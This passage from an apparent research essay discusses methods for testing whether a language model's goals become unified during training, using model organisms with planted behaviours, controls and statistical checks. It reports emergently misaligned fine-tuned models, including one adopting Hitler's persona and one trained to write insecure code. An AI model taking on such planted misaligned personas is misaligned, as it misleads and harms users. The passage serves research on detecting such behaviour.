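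The bracket models also show how a metric can mislead. Forcing the attention heads to attend equally to every earlier position lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Some heads whose attention patterns predicted the nesting rule interfered with it. A metric that works on familiar tasks should therefore also be tested on unfamiliar ones.

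For language models, researchers could build a patchwork from known habits. In *Pando* (2026), each model learns a planted decision tree that gives a yes-or-no answer based on some of ten named fields. Teaching one model a different tree for each kind of task would give it separate habits with a known structure. Researchers could also compile a simple program directly into a model's weights, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes. They would then know the structure for certain, but such models are far simpler than a trained agent.

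Matching the two kinds of control is harder. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no convincing run in which a model learned a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned while fitting the training data equally well. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests a way to vary how widely a taught behaviour spreads. The model is first trained to respond under a special prompt as it would by default. In all nine conditions, behaviour then taught under that prompt spread more widely than it did without this first step. Training on the same behavioural data with and without the step could therefore produce a broader and a narrower version of one model.

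A negative control must also be competent. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half of them, and gave the other half random policies. They trained classifiers to distinguish the solutions from the random policies. But a random policy lacks skill as well as a goal, so a classifier could succeed by detecting skill alone.

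### When a control fails for the wrong reason

Fine-tuning can damage a positive control so badly that it looks like a patchwork. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each. Another model then sorted the answers to each question into positions, grouping two answers together only if a single agent could sincerely hold both. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Narrowly fine-tuned models contradicted themselves more. A model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities across its 20 answers when asked who it was. Another model, reported to have adopted Hitler's persona, was as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself.

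Mixing ordinary data into the training restored normal coherence in two models with political slants. The forum post *your model organisms might be fried* also reports that most deliberately altered models have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. One commenter, who had helped build some of the altered models, replied that training those models without reasoning probably explained their broken reasoning. Another called much of the remaining evidence of damage weak. A model in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) keeps more of its coherence relative to the strength of its planted behaviour, so the damage is at least partly avoidable.

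Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking that the planted behaviour appears only when it should, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its text and activations still look normal. To limit the damage, they mix the weights of the altered and original models:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *qW*(altered).

Raising *q* in a negative control also tests a metric, because it should strengthen the control's habits without giving them a shared objective. If the metric rises with *q* in the control, it probably measures how strong the habits are rather than whether they have merged.

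Each control needs more than one training recipe. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. Although they matched how often the models showed each quirk, the training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools found it. Activation oracles, models that describe another model's activations in words, succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time on these models but only 16.3 per cent of the time on copies that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. A metric should therefore separate positive from negative controls across several recipes, and the people who calculate it shouldn't know which is which.

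### Whether the measures shift together

If one reorganisation unifies a model's goals, the measures should shift at about the same step. Change-point analysis looks for such shifts. In its simplest form, it tries every way of dividing a series of scores into an earlier and a later part, and chooses the division that minimises

Σ(*y* − earlier average)² + Σ(*y* − later average)².

The first sum covers the scores before the division and the second covers those after it. The method always finds a best division, even when the scores never change suddenly. For a score that rises in a straight line, the best division is exactly halfway through, so two measures that rise steadily for unrelated reasons will seem to shift together in the middle of the run. Researchers should therefore check whether a step fits the scores better than a straight line.

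The resemblance between neighbouring checkpoints matters here too. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and fades steadily with distance, *n* checkpoints are worth roughly

*n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones when estimating an average. With 40 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, that is only about four. A test that assumes 40 independent scores will find far too many change points. Researchers can instead simulate series with the same correlation but no shift, and see how often these produce a step as large as the observed one.

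Repeating part of the training is better still. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method called spawning, in which two copies of one checkpoint continue training with different random influences, such as the order of the data. Researchers could spawn copies shortly before an apparent shift. If every copy shifts at a similar step, chance events after the copies split are an unlikely cause. The copies share all earlier training, so they can't replace fully separate runs.

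Testing many metrics raises the chance of a false positive. If nothing changed and researchers ran 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, they would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the level by the number of tests, so that each test here would need a *p*-value below 0.0025. A better plan is to choose one main metric for each of the three predictions in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

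*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the analysis found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions. In the paper's own example, an uncorrected search of a language model with random weights still found activations that correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. A statistical correction fixes that case. In harder cases, an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network, so the paper recommends running the whole analysis on random networks for comparison. For goal unification, researchers should also run the analysis on the checkpoints of a negative control, which becomes more capable and less random without acquiring a shared objective.

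If the main metrics shift together, coincidence is unlikely. If three measures each jump once, at random, among 40 intervals, the chance that the second and third measures both jump within one interval of the first is about 1 in 180. But a new data mix or learning rate could move all three at once, so researchers should check the training log. They should also track measures that unification shouldn't affect, such as success on instructed tasks. If those jump at the same step, a general change in the model is the simpler explanation.

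A sudden shift may also be temporary. Some of the bracket models seemed to go through phases of using the first-symbol habit on unfamiliar strings before settling on the counting rule. A method that allows only one change point could miss the return.

A steep curve also doesn't show that a model has passed through a phase transition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that claim requires a statistic, preferably other than the performance score being explained, that distinguishes the two states and changes more sharply as models or datasets grow. Component sharing would be a better candidate than agreement between choices. Unification could also happen gradually, so the lack of a sharp step is not evidence against it.

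### What each side could still say

If a large model passes every test in the first row of the table, and the metrics have told good controls apart, a goal realist would say that researchers have found the state that makes the model act as it does. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) traces this kind of view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause behaviour.

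If changing one component redirects the model in ten kinds of task, those tasks depend on something shared, though there is some reason to doubt that it should be called a goal. A reductionist could say that the researchers have found a compact mechanism and chosen that name for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can reproduce one network's behaviour, and that a single circuit can have several interpretations. On Rajcic and Søgaard's view, the result would show only that a formal model with one goal fits the system well.

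After a negative result, a reductionist would say that the model had only habits. A realist could answer that the researchers tested the wrong candidate goal, that the objective was too widely distributed to find, or that the model has several real goals. Any of these could be true, but a realist who can always propose another goal has made no prediction.

Both sides should therefore commit to a prediction before anyone tests the late checkpoint. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the usual conception of goals as states that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to organise behaviour. On this conception, a realist should name the candidate goal and predict that changing the relevant component will redirect the model in kinds of task that RL never used. The realist should also predict that new information about how to reach the goal will change the model's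 actions in those tasks without further training.

A reductionist who thinks the model is a patchwork should expect both effects to be strong in tasks that resemble training and to weaken as tasks become less familiar. The reductionist should also expect a list of habits fitted to earlier choices to predict new choices at least as well as a single objective does.

Let *T* be the effect that changing the component has in untrained tasks, divided by the effect it has in coding. The controls can show which values of *T* are high or low. If *T* averages 0.8 in positive controls and 0.1 in negative ones, a value of 0.7 at a late checkpoint would count against the patchwork prediction, and a value of 0.2 would count against the realist prediction. A value of 0.45 would not settle which prediction is right.

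Some reductionists may make no prediction, because they could accept that a model is unified and still regard its goal as a summary of its behaviour. They would then disagree with realists about what "goal" means, which no measurement of a model can settle.
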